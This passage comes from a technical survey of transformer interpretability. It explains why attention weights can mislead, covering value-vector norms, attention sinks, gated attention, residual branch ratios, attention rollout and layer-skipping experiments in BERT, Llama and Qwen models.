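$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = x\,W_V W_O$$

where $W_V$ produces the value vector and $W_O$ is the matrix that the head applies last. Token $j$ adds a vector of length $w_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 contributes 1.0. The token with a quarter of the weight contributes 12.5 times as much.

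Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight alone. They applied it to BERT, using the passages that Clark and colleagues had collected. In a typical head, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22 percent of the average, and for some tokens the lengths varied systematically with the weights. One was BERT's separator token, which marks the end of each piece of text and gets very large weights. Its rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so its vector tended to be shorter where its weight was larger. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

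Clark and colleagues reported that BERT gives large attention weights to separators, full stops and commas, but these tokens generally contribute little. Common words like "the" tend to have short vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mostly by shortening their vectors rather than by giving them less weight.

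To test the measure, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word to its German source. They then compared the matches with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent using weights and 25.0 percent using contributions. Two standard word-matching programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 percent and 21.0 percent.

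The advantage over plain weights is modest, since the weight-based error rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across five training runs. These error rates come from pairing each German word with the English word that the model has just read. Pairing it with the word the model is about to write raised the error rate to 47.7 percent for weights and 41.4 percent for contributions, so neither did well.

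The length of a contribution is an imperfect measure of its importance to the output. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may ignore a vector's direction. The measure also leaves out the skip path. It does correct the mistake of assuming that a high attention weight means a large contribution, because a token can't add much through a head if its vector there is close to zero.

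### Attention sinks

This mistake matters most for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight despite having little content. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention goes to separators. Most of Clark and colleagues' passages had 128 tokens, including two separators, so evenly spread attention would give the two separators about 1/64 of the total.

Separators give more than 90 percent of their attention weight to themselves and each other, so they probably don't gather a summary of the whole passage for other tokens to use. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the current token. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the weights on separators also had very little effect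 on BERT's predictions. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found fit this explanation well.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight of zero. It can still contribute almost nothing to the output by giving nearly all the weight to a token whose vector is almost zero.

In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes how the first token gets so much weight. The score behind a weight is

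$$q \cdot k = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the query and the key. The first token's key is unusually short, which should lower its score, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, and this more than makes up for its length. Its value vector is short too, so the large weight brings in very little.

A sink can still be important to the model because it can keep the head's output small. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, deleting the token with the short vector leaves the other with a weight of 1, which raises its contribution from 1.0 to 5.0. This would help explain an earlier finding by Xiao and colleagues that models that process long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens work much better if they also keep the sink.

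### Why sinks form

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's information with a weighted average of other tokens' information. Over many layers and long texts, this averaging could make the tokens' vectors too similar for the model to tell apart.

They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another. For each route between the two tokens, they multiply the weights along it, then add up the products. Suppose there is one head per layer and each token puts 0.8 of its attention weight on the sink. Leaving aside the skip path, an attention step between two other tokens has a weight of at most 0.2, so a route with two such steps adds at most 0.04 to the limit. The limit treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real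 model changing a token would also change them.

Deeper models and longer texts offer more routes, so this account predicts stronger sinks in both. Barbero and colleagues tested the effect of length by training models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the pieces got longer.

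In three Llama 3.1 models, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention weight on average rose with model size, from 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73 percent in the 70-billion one and 78 percent in the 405-billion one. This fits the prediction about size, but a larger model may simply have more specialised heads that are idle on most texts.

One study compared Gemma 7B with and without its beginning-of-text marker. When the marker was missing, the effect of changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the other tokens' vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In the study's own small models, if the marker had always come first in training, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model that is failing so badly may not show what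 attention sinks do in normal operation.

The marker itself isn't essential for sinks to form. The small models trained without it in first position still formed sinks on whatever token came first, though in fewer heads.

One head in Gemma 7B shows the idle state clearly. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest. The head is an apostrophe detector that is usually off, but someone reading only the attention weights would think its main function involved the beginning of the text.

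### Giving heads another way to switch off

If sinks form because heads have no other way to switch off, adding an off switch should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tried this by multiplying each head's result by a gate:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the weighted sum of value vectors, $X$ is the normalised input to the layer, $W_\theta$ is a matrix learned in training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

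The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent, and in one layer from 83 percent to 4 percent. Qiu and colleagues attribute these drops to gates that are often close to zero and depend on the token being updated.

The gated models also predicted text better. In a 15-billion-parameter model, gating lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding a similar or larger number of parameters in other ways, such as more heads, lowered it only to about 5.95. Gated models also scored more than 10 points higher on RULER, a test of handling long texts, when the texts were longer than those in training.

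These results count against Barbero and colleagues' strongest claim, that sinks are necessary for learning to use long texts well. They are compatible with the weaker claim that a model needs some way to limit mixing and uses a sink if the architecture provides nothing better. The fact that the sinks disappeared also supports the older idea that attention to empty tokens is a way of doing nothing.

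Gating makes the weights look more meaningful, because they no longer pile up on an empty token, but it adds another factor that they leave out. With a single gate $g_i$ for the whole head, token $j$ contributes

$$g_i\, w_{ij}\, \|f(x_j)\|$$

A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 3 would contribute 2.7 in an ordinary head, but only 0.054 if the head has a gate at 0.02. A large weight on the first token is a sign that a head is idle in an ungated model, but an idle head in a gated model can put its weight on a plausible word instead.

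## How is a layer's reliance on its skip path measured?

Attention weights also leave out the skip path. If the vector on that path is 50 times as long as the heads' combined output, even a striking attention pattern hardly changes the token's vector. The branch ratio compares these two lengths.

### The branch ratio

A transformer layer has two computed branches, so the branch ratio comes in three versions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measure all of them:

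$$b_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\|a\|}{\|h\|}, \qquad b_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\|m\|}{\|h + a\|}, \qquad b_{\text{layer}} = \frac{\|a + m\|}{\|h\|}$$

The MLP's output is compared with $h + a$ because the attention output has already been added to the stream before the MLP's output is. The ratio for the whole layer isn't the sum of the attention and MLP ratios. If attention adds (1, 0) and the MLP adds (−1, 0), each branch has a ratio above zero, but the layer's ratio is zero.

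Some vision papers report the inverse, the length on the skip path divided by the length of the branch's output. A branch ratio of 0.2 then appears as 5, and a larger number means the layer relies more on its skip path. Averages can't be converted from one form to the other. Branch ratios of 0.1 and 0.5 average 0.3, but their inverses, 10 and 2, average 6, which corresponds to a branch ratio of 0.17.

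### Length and direction

The ratio ignores direction, so Csordás and colleagues also measure the cosine of the angle between a branch's output and the stream that it joins:

$$\cos(a, h) = \frac{a \cdot h}{\|a\|\,\|h\|}$$

For the MLP, the cosine (from −1 to 1) is taken between $m$ and $h + a$, and for the whole layer, between $a + m$ and $h$. A value near zero is read as a sign that the branch writes something new, a negative value as erasure, and a positive value as reinforcement of what is already there.

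A two-dimensional example shows why the ratio isn't enough. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, and two possible branches each have length 1. Both branches have a ratio of 0.2.

| | Branch (0.8, −0.6) | Branch (−0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the stream | 0 | −1 |
| New stream | (3.8, 3.4) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| New length | 5.1 | 4 |
| Change of direction | about 11° | none |
| Readout along (0.8, −0.6) | from 0 to 1 | stays at 0 |
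| New stream after normalisation | (1.05, 0.94) | (0.85, 1.13) |

The readout is the dot product of the stream with a fixed direction, which a later neuron could compute to detect a feature. Of the two branches, only the first changes the readout.

The last row uses root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The original stream, (3, 4), also normalises to (0.85, 1.13), so the next branch receives the same input as if the second branch had added nothing. Ferrando and colleagues note that models such as Llama 2 use this normalisation instead of the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, so it would also remove the effect of a branch that added the same number to every entry.

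The second branch's one lasting effect is to shorten the vector that the skip path carries onwards. A later branch of length 1 therefore has a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.2 and can turn the stream a little further.

### How far to trust the cosine

Csordás and colleagues point out two limits of their reading. One is that a branch can erase and write at the same time. The two branches in the example add up to (0.2, −1.4), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the stream. This sum would count as erasure, even though it moves the readout from 0 to 1, as the first branch does alone. The share of a branch's squared length perpendicular to the stream is $1 - \cos^2$, which is 99 percent at a cosine of −0.1.

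The other limit is superposition. The stream holds many features at once, and the cosine compares the branch with their sum. Suppose the stream consists of 100 features of length 1, all at right angles, so that its length is 10. A branch that completely deletes one of them has a cosine of only −0.1. A branch that writes a new feature can also have a cosine of −0.1 if the new feature is not at right angles to the existing ones. A small negative cosine could therefore mean that the branch is deleting a feature or that it is writing a new one.

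The cosine can still be useful for comparing layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, average the three cosines at each layer and define the model's "effective depth" as the point where the average changes from negative to positive. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, this was layer 16 on two datasets and layer 11 on a third. Two other measures, based on how early the stream yields something like the model's final prediction, put it at layers 23 and 24 on all three datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. The name "effective depth" is also too strong for a cosine measure, since a layer that reinforces what is in the stream may still be needed.

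### The ratio before any training

Branch ratios can fall steadily with depth in a network that has learned nothing. Suppose the starting vector has length 1, every layer adds a vector of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream that enters layer $\ell$ has a squared length of $\ell$, so

$$b_\ell = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

The ratio is 1 at layer 1, 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.125 at layer 64. Layer 1 turns the stream by 45 degrees and layer 64 by about 7.

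Both assumptions are reasonable for untrained networks of the kind now in common use. These networks normalise the input to each branch, so the outputs all have about the same length, and random vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to each other. *Transforming Rank* measured the growth of the stream in untrained networks with 384 MLP blocks. When the branch outputs were also normalised, the root mean square of the stream's entries grew from 1 to about 19.7, close to the formula's prediction of $\sqrt{385}$, or 19.6. With normalisation only at the input, it grew to about 14.5, because the ReLU in each branch makes the output shorter.

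For any layer, trained or not, the ratio and the cosine together determine how much the stream grows:

$$\|h_{\text{out}}\|^2 = \|h\|^2\,(1 + 2\,b\cos + b^2)$$

In the example with the stream (3, 4), this gives 25 × 1.04 = 26 for the first branch and 25 × 0.64 = 16 for the second.

Training could cancel the decline by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that most models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the stream grew rapidly with depth while the branch outputs grew more slowly. *Transforming Rank* compares two sizes of GPT-2 with randomly initialised copies. The trained models' streams grew faster than the copies' streams, with most of the growth in the last few blocks. That comparison used a single prompt, and the details varied with the token.

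A low ratio in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that training made the layer unimportant. The simple baseline predicts a ratio of 0.125 at layer 64. A ratio of 0.03 there, or a sudden drop between neighbouring layers, would need another explanation.

The baseline also depends on where the network applies normalisation. The original transformer and BERT normalise the stream after each addition, which resets its length. In an untrained network of this kind, the ratio stays the same at every depth. If the ratio falls with depth in BERT, training is therefore a more likely cause than it would be in Llama.

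### A ratio based on derivatives

*Transforming Rank* defines its "branch-to-skip ratio" on a layer's derivative instead of its output. Take a block that computes $h_{\text{out}} = h + f(h)$, and change its input by a tiny vector $\delta$. The output changes by $\delta + J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $f$. The skip path passes on $\delta$, and the branch contributes $J\delta$. The ratio compares the two matrices involved:

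$$r = \frac{\|J\|_F}{\|I\|_F} = \frac{\|J\|_F}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $d$ is the width of the stream, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Roughly, $r$ is the typical size of the branch's response to a small random change in its input, divided by the size of that change.

Either ratio can be zero when the other is not. If a branch adds the same vector of length 1 to every token, its output ratio on a stream of length 5 is 0.2, but its derivative ratio is zero because its output doesn't depend on its input. Conversely, a branch may output zero for one input and still change its output a lot when that input changes slightly. In an untrained network with ReLU neurons and normalised branch inputs, the two ratios should be nearly equal, and both eventually fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, but they need not stay equal during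 training.

The derivative version suits studies of how a network learns, because backpropagation uses the same derivatives. A network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ routes between output and input, since each route can take either the branch or the skip path at every block. Each branch on a route multiplies the route's strength by about $r$, so at $r = 0.1$ a route through three branches has a strength of about 0.001.

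Routes through several branches far outnumber routes through one, which partly makes up for this. Even so, *Transforming Rank* found that in an untrained network with 48 MLP blocks, routes through only three of them contributed most. When the branches were scaled down by a factor of $\sqrt{48}$, the route that skips every branch contributed most. A network with small ratios therefore starts out more like a collection of shallow networks than like one deep network. The paper cautions that a weak training signal can still have a large effect on what a network learns.

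### How much of a token comes from other tokens

For attention, a more specific measure is how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. The branch ratio doesn't quite measure this, because a token can also attend to itself. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, separate the token's own contribution from that of other tokens.

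They studied BERT and similar models, which add the attention output to the skip path and then apply LayerNorm to the sum. For a sum $y$ with average entry $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(y)$, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - \mu(y)}{\sigma(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. If $y$ is a sum of parts $y_j$, one can process each part separately with

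$$g(y_j) = \frac{y_j - \mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)} \odot \gamma$$

The parts then add up exactly to the normalised output, apart from the constant $\beta$, because each is divided by the same number, the standard deviation of the whole sum.

With $w^{h}_{ij}$ for the attention weights in head $h$ and $f^{h}(x_j)$ for the vectors they multiply, the part that comes from other tokens and the part that comes from the token itself are

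$$c_i = g\Big(\sum_h \sum_{j \ne i} w^{h}_{ij} f^{h}(x_j)\Big), \qquad p_i = g\Big(x_i + \sum_h w^{h}_{ii} f^{h}(x_i)\Big)$$

and the mixing ratio is

$$\text{mix}_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

If a token's attention weight on itself were zero and there were no normalisation, a branch ratio of $b$ would give a mixing ratio of $b/(1+b)$. A branch ratio of 0.2 would give a mixing ratio of 0.17, and a branch ratio of 1, where the branch and skip vectors are equally long, would give 0.5.

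Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to 32 masked language models, which learn by predicting hidden words in a text. These were BERT in five sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and RoBERTa, a related model, in two sizes. They compared the full mixing ratio with four simpler versions. On Wikipedia text, the averages were:

| What the measure counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
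|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half of the total assigned to the skip path | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, including the skip path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, including the skip path and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Measured by attention weights alone, almost all of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, but this share falls below a fifth when the skip path and normalisation are included. The measure that includes both gave the lowest share in every size of model and on three other datasets. The share varied widely between individual tokens, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base.

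The ratio is low mainly because the attention output is much shorter than the vector on the skip path. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the matrices in BERT-base's heads shrink a random vector to 0.88 of its length on average, which explains only a small part of the gap. Another cause they identify is that heads give large weights to tokens with short vectors, such as separators. The learned scaling in the normalisation accounts for the smaller drop from 22.3 to 18.8 percent. In BERT-tiny, the smallest model, the matrices lengthen vectors instead, and the mixing ratio is 37 percent, compared with 15 percent in BERT-large.

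The ratio also varies with the type of word. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, hidden words had ratios of 19 to 30 percent, while the overall average was 15 to 20 percent. This makes sense because a model can only work out a hidden word from its context, so the word's vector should take in more from other tokens. Common words also took in more context than rare ones, which kept more of their own information. This difference between common and rare words was stronger in BERT-large but was missing or reversed in the smaller models.

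Earlier studies found that replacing the learned patterns of many attention heads with uniform attention reduced performance only slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that low mixing ratios may explain this, which is plausible, but vector length alone can't establish it. Their measure also excludes the MLP, which could amplify or remove what attention added.

### The half-and-half assumption

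The figures near 50 percent in the table come from an assumption about the skip path and not from a measurement. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it while tracing attention in later layers back to the input words. If $W$ is the matrix of a layer's attention weights and $V$ contains the tokens' vectors, they describe the layer as

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + WV = (W + I)\,V$$

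Each row of $W$ adds up to 1, so each row of $W + I$ adds up to 2. Dividing by 2 gives

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout assumes that every token keeps half of itself at each layer and takes the other half from the attention output. It multiplies the matrices of these weights across layers to compute each input word's share in each token at later layers.

The derivation treats the attention output as an average of the tokens' vectors, but in a real layer each head first multiplies those vectors by its own matrices, which can make them much shorter. The error also grows with depth. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers keeps half of a token's own contribution, only about 0.02 percent remains after the last layer. If each layer keeps 81 percent, as the full mixing ratio suggests, about 8 percent remains.

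Rollout did well in Abnar and Zuidema's main test. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then measured each word's importance by replacing it with a blank. Raw attention weights in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with importance, while rollout reached 0.71. On a larger model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, raw attention and rollout both correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance scores (0.09 and 0.13). Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. They add that, unless corrected, it favours the earliest tokens in models that generate text, where tokens can only attend backwards.

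Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested directly whether measured ratios work better than fixed ones. They trained BERT-base on three tasks: judging sentiment (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). For each task, they used rollout with different per-layer measures to rank the input words, then compared the results with importance scores based on gradients. The rank correlations were:

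| Per-layer measure | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, no skip path | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, fixed half for the skip path | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured skip path | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, no skip path | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths, fixed half for the skip path | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured skip path | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the layer's first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
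| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Measured ratios did better than a fixed ratio of one half on all three tasks, whether the measure used weights or lengths. Compared with ignoring the skip path, the fixed ratio improved results when the measure used lengths. When the measure used weights, the fixed ratio made almost no difference on two tasks and worsened results on the third.

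The second-to-last row, which uses Kobayashi and colleagues' full measure, shows that counting more of a layer's operations can make a measure worse. A BERT layer normalises after attention and again after the MLP, but their measure stops after the first normalisation. Modarressi and colleagues found that the few extreme learned weights in one normalisation tend to be opposite to those in the other. They suspect that the second normalisation partly cancels the first, and that stopping between them therefore distorts the result. The finding that the skip path dominates still holds, since the mixing ratio in BERT-base is only 22.3 percent when the measure leaves out normalisation.

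The gradient scores are only estimates of importance, as in Jain and Wallace's comparison. Modarressi and colleagues also leave out most of the MLP's effect, because its nonlinearity prevents an exact split into one part per token.

Researchers still use the fixed half. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer and describes rollout as a close readout of how the model routes information. That description fits the attention weights better than the fixed half, which doesn't come from the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more careful. It uses words like "influence" only for what the rollout calculation contains, and says they don't describe exactly how the model's internal vectors change.

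## What have branch comparisons found, and do layers with small branches matter?

Since the first ResNets in 2015, researchers have mostly found that a layer with a skip path adds a short vector to a much longer one. In experiments that skip or remove layers, such layers hardly matter for some purposes but do matter for others. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on predictions further on in the text, but it changes the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an earlier layer does.

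### Small responses in image networks

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced ResNets, compared them with "plain" networks of the same depth, width and number of weights but without skip paths. Very deep plain networks had higher training error than shallower ones. With a skip path, a layer only has to learn a change to its input, and the ResNet team expected the useful changes to be small. To check this on CIFAR-10, they measured the standard deviation of each convolution's output. They measured it after batch normalisation, which gives every channel a learned average and spread, and before the skip path joins. The outputs were generally smaller in ResNets than in plain networks.

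This fits the team's expectation, but the measurement compares a branch with a layer in another network rather than with its own skip path, so it isn't a branch ratio. A branch output with a standard deviation of 0.1 is a minor addition to a skip path with a standard deviation of 1, but a major one if the skip path's standard deviation is also 0.1.

The following year, Veit and colleagues deleted layers from trained ResNets. According to Csordás and colleagues, this work suggested that ResNets behave like an ensemble of shallow networks. Deleting a layer need not break a ResNet, because other routes from input to output remain. In a ResNet with three blocks, deleting one branch leaves four of the eight routes open. A plain network has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it. The remaining routes don't guarantee that a deletion is harmless, though, because some routes matter more than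 others and the later branches now receive an input that differs from those in training.

### Class tokens and image tokens

In the study that measured attention distances in vision transformers, Raghu and colleagues also divided the length of the skip-path vector by the length of the branch output, which is the inverse of the branch ratio. This value was much higher throughout a vision transformer trained on ImageNet than in a ResNet50, so the transformer's branches added relatively less. Some of the gap may come from the architectures, since they normalise in different places and could have different ratios even before training.

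Comparing different tokens within the transformer is more informative. Besides the tokens for image patches, the model has a class token, which is used to compute the final answer. In the first half of the network, the skip path carried most of the class token's signal, while the branches contributed a lot to the image tokens. In the second half, this was reversed. The stream growth found in an untrained network can't easily explain the reversal, because it lowers every token's branch ratio with depth, whereas the class token's ratio rose. Plausibly, the model first processes the patches and then gathers the result in the class token. An average over all tokens would have hidden the class token's pattern, because there are many image tokens and only one class token.

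Raghu and colleagues then trained vision transformers with no skip paths in one chosen block. In the normal model, early and late layers have similar activations, but in these models the activations before the block had little in common with those after it. Removing the skip paths from a block in the middle of the network reduced performance by 4 percent.

That loss is small for a path that carries most of the vector, but the models had trained without it from the start, so the chosen block could learn to pass on what later layers needed. Cutting the skip path in a finished model would probably do much more damage. The experiment also did not test whether the model could do without the block's computed branches, because it removed the skip path instead.

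### The second half of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured branch ratios and cosines in Llama 3.1 70B on ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The ratios were fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention.

The untrained baseline, $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, falls too gradually to explain the drop near the middle, going from 0.158 at layer 40 to 0.156 at layer 41.

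The cosines changed at the same place. They were near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a few layers, and then mostly negative until the middle, where they turned positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a change from erasing information to strengthening what is already in the stream. Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters showed similar patterns. In the Qwen 3 models, the ratios fell less in the later layers, and the 32-billion-parameter model seemed to use all its layers, with the early ones contributing less than the late ones.

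### What skipping a layer changes

To find out what the layers do, Csordás and colleagues ran the model on a text, recorded the stream, and ran it again with one layer skipped, so that the next layer received the skipped layer's input. If a later layer $l$ normally adds the vector $\Delta_l$ and now adds $\bar\Delta_l$, the effect on that layer is

$$\frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

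If the later layer adds (3, 4) in the normal run and (3, 3) when the earlier layer is missing, the change has length 1 and the normal output has length 5, so the effect is 1/5, or 0.2. Because the formula divides by the length of the later layer's output, a layer with a small branch can still show a large effect. The effect on the model's output is the length of the change in the list of next-token probabilities.

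A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only for the tokens up to a randomly chosen point in the text and measured the effects only after that point. This separates a layer's use for the current prediction from its use for later ones:

| What the skipping could affect | Layer in the first half | Layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of later layers, all tokens | large effect | small effect |
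| Predictions, all tokens | large effect | about as large |
| Outputs of later layers, later tokens only | large effect | almost none, except from a few layers at the top |
| Predictions, later tokens only | larger effect | much smaller effect |

The second and fourth rows show the main result. Skipping a late layer has about as much effect as skipping an early one when the measurement includes the tokens at which the layer was skipped, but much less when it includes only later tokens. Late layers therefore contribute mostly to the current prediction. The first row shows that they also depend little on each other, so each seems to adjust a partly formed prediction independently.

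A layer with a small branch can have a large effect on the prediction because the output depends on particular directions in the stream, not on its overall length. Suppose the stream is (50, 0) and a late layer adds (0, 1). The branch ratio is 0.02, and the stream turns by about 1 degree. Suppose the first coordinate contributes equally to the scores of two candidate words, while each unit of the second adds 2 to the first word's score only. Ignoring the final normalisation, the layer raises the first word's probability from 50 to 88 percent.

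Part of the weak effect on later tokens is unavoidable. A layer's output at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in higher layers, so a layer near the top has few chances to do so, and the last layer has none. But a layer just past the middle still has nearly half the network above it, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over all tokens and problems, because some late layers might matter only rarely. This makes the small effects more convincing, since no token in the sample depended much on those layers, but the large effects less informative, since a single unusual token can produce one. The sample was also only ten mathematics problems, so it could miss texts on which the late layers matter for later tokens.

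The contrast also appeared in the other Llama 3.1 models and, less clearly, in Qwen 3. It held in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B too, although all layers there mattered somewhat more for later predictions. Qwen 3 32B was again an exception. Its late layers also had little effect on later tokens, but its early layers seemed to work independently of each other until around layer 40, where a single layer gathered most of the information from earlier tokens.

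Predictions read from intermediate layers support the idea that the second half of the network refines the prediction. The logit lens takes the stream partway through the network and applies the model's final normalisation and score matrix, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In Llama 3.1 70B, this early prediction began to approach the final one at about the layer where the cosines turned positive, and the five most likely tokens also began to match.

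Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful to use half of a network to refine probabilities, because most uses of a model depend only on the few most likely tokens. But in a comparison of 132 models, they found that deeper models tended to score better on benchmarks, even after they accounted for width. Extra layers can evidently be useful without performing a new kind of computation.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

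If late layers are a reserve for difficult cases, an average over ordinary text could make them look idle. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

For a three-layer network whose layers have importances of 3, 2 and 1, the depth score is 10/6, or about 1.7. With the importances reversed, it is 14/6, or about 2.3. The experiment used 20 problems at each difficulty level in a mathematics dataset, and 20 for each number of steps in a dataset of questions that require combining several facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. However, a layer's importance was defined by its effect on later tokens, so extra work in the late layers that affected only the current token would not have raised the score.

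Hu and colleagues looked for the same pattern with their measure of effective depth, the layer at which the average cosine turns positive. They compared common-sense questions (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME24). They also compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write out long chains of reasoning. As a share of all layers, the effective depth was:

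| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Its reasoning version | 28 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Its reasoning version | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Its reasoning version | 48 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
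| Its reasoning version | 64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share is stable across model sizes, kinds of training and levels of difficulty. Reasoning models would then give better answers because they write more tokens, not because they do more with each one. The table supports this for the reasoning versions, which show no consistent increase. The evidence for stability across difficulty and size is weaker, because the share in the two deeper models was a little higher for mathematics than for common-sense questions, and the 64-layer model had the highest shares overall. A measure based on the logit lens was also unstable enough that it could easily miss a modest effect of difficulty. It gave one reasoning model an effective depth of layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

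The three datasets also differ in many ways besides difficulty, and both studies combined results from many tokens. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled task in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. Models read short family stories and named the relationship between two people. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. That story has two steps, and others had up to ten. The answer was always a single token, so the researchers could study the one position where the model produced it. They tested models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories for each number of steps.

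Branch ratios and cosines differed little between easy and hard stories. In most models, later layers made smaller contributions, as Csordás and colleagues had described. In some middle and later layers, contributions were slightly larger for longer stories when averaged over all tokens, but not at the last token, where one might expect most of the relevant computation. The cosines differed a little between short and long stories, but the direction of the difference varied across model families.

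In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the logit lens showed the right answer starting to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. In most smaller models, the answer started to appear at the same layer regardless of story length, but these models solved few of the stories.

The last layers sometimes changed the output for the worse. On ten-step stories, the early readout from Phi-4-Reasoning's intermediate layers was correct as much as 50 percent of the time, but the model's final output was correct only 10 percent of the time. Its most likely final token was often a blank line like those in fill-in exercises. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model needed a different prompt format.

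### Following a relation through the layers

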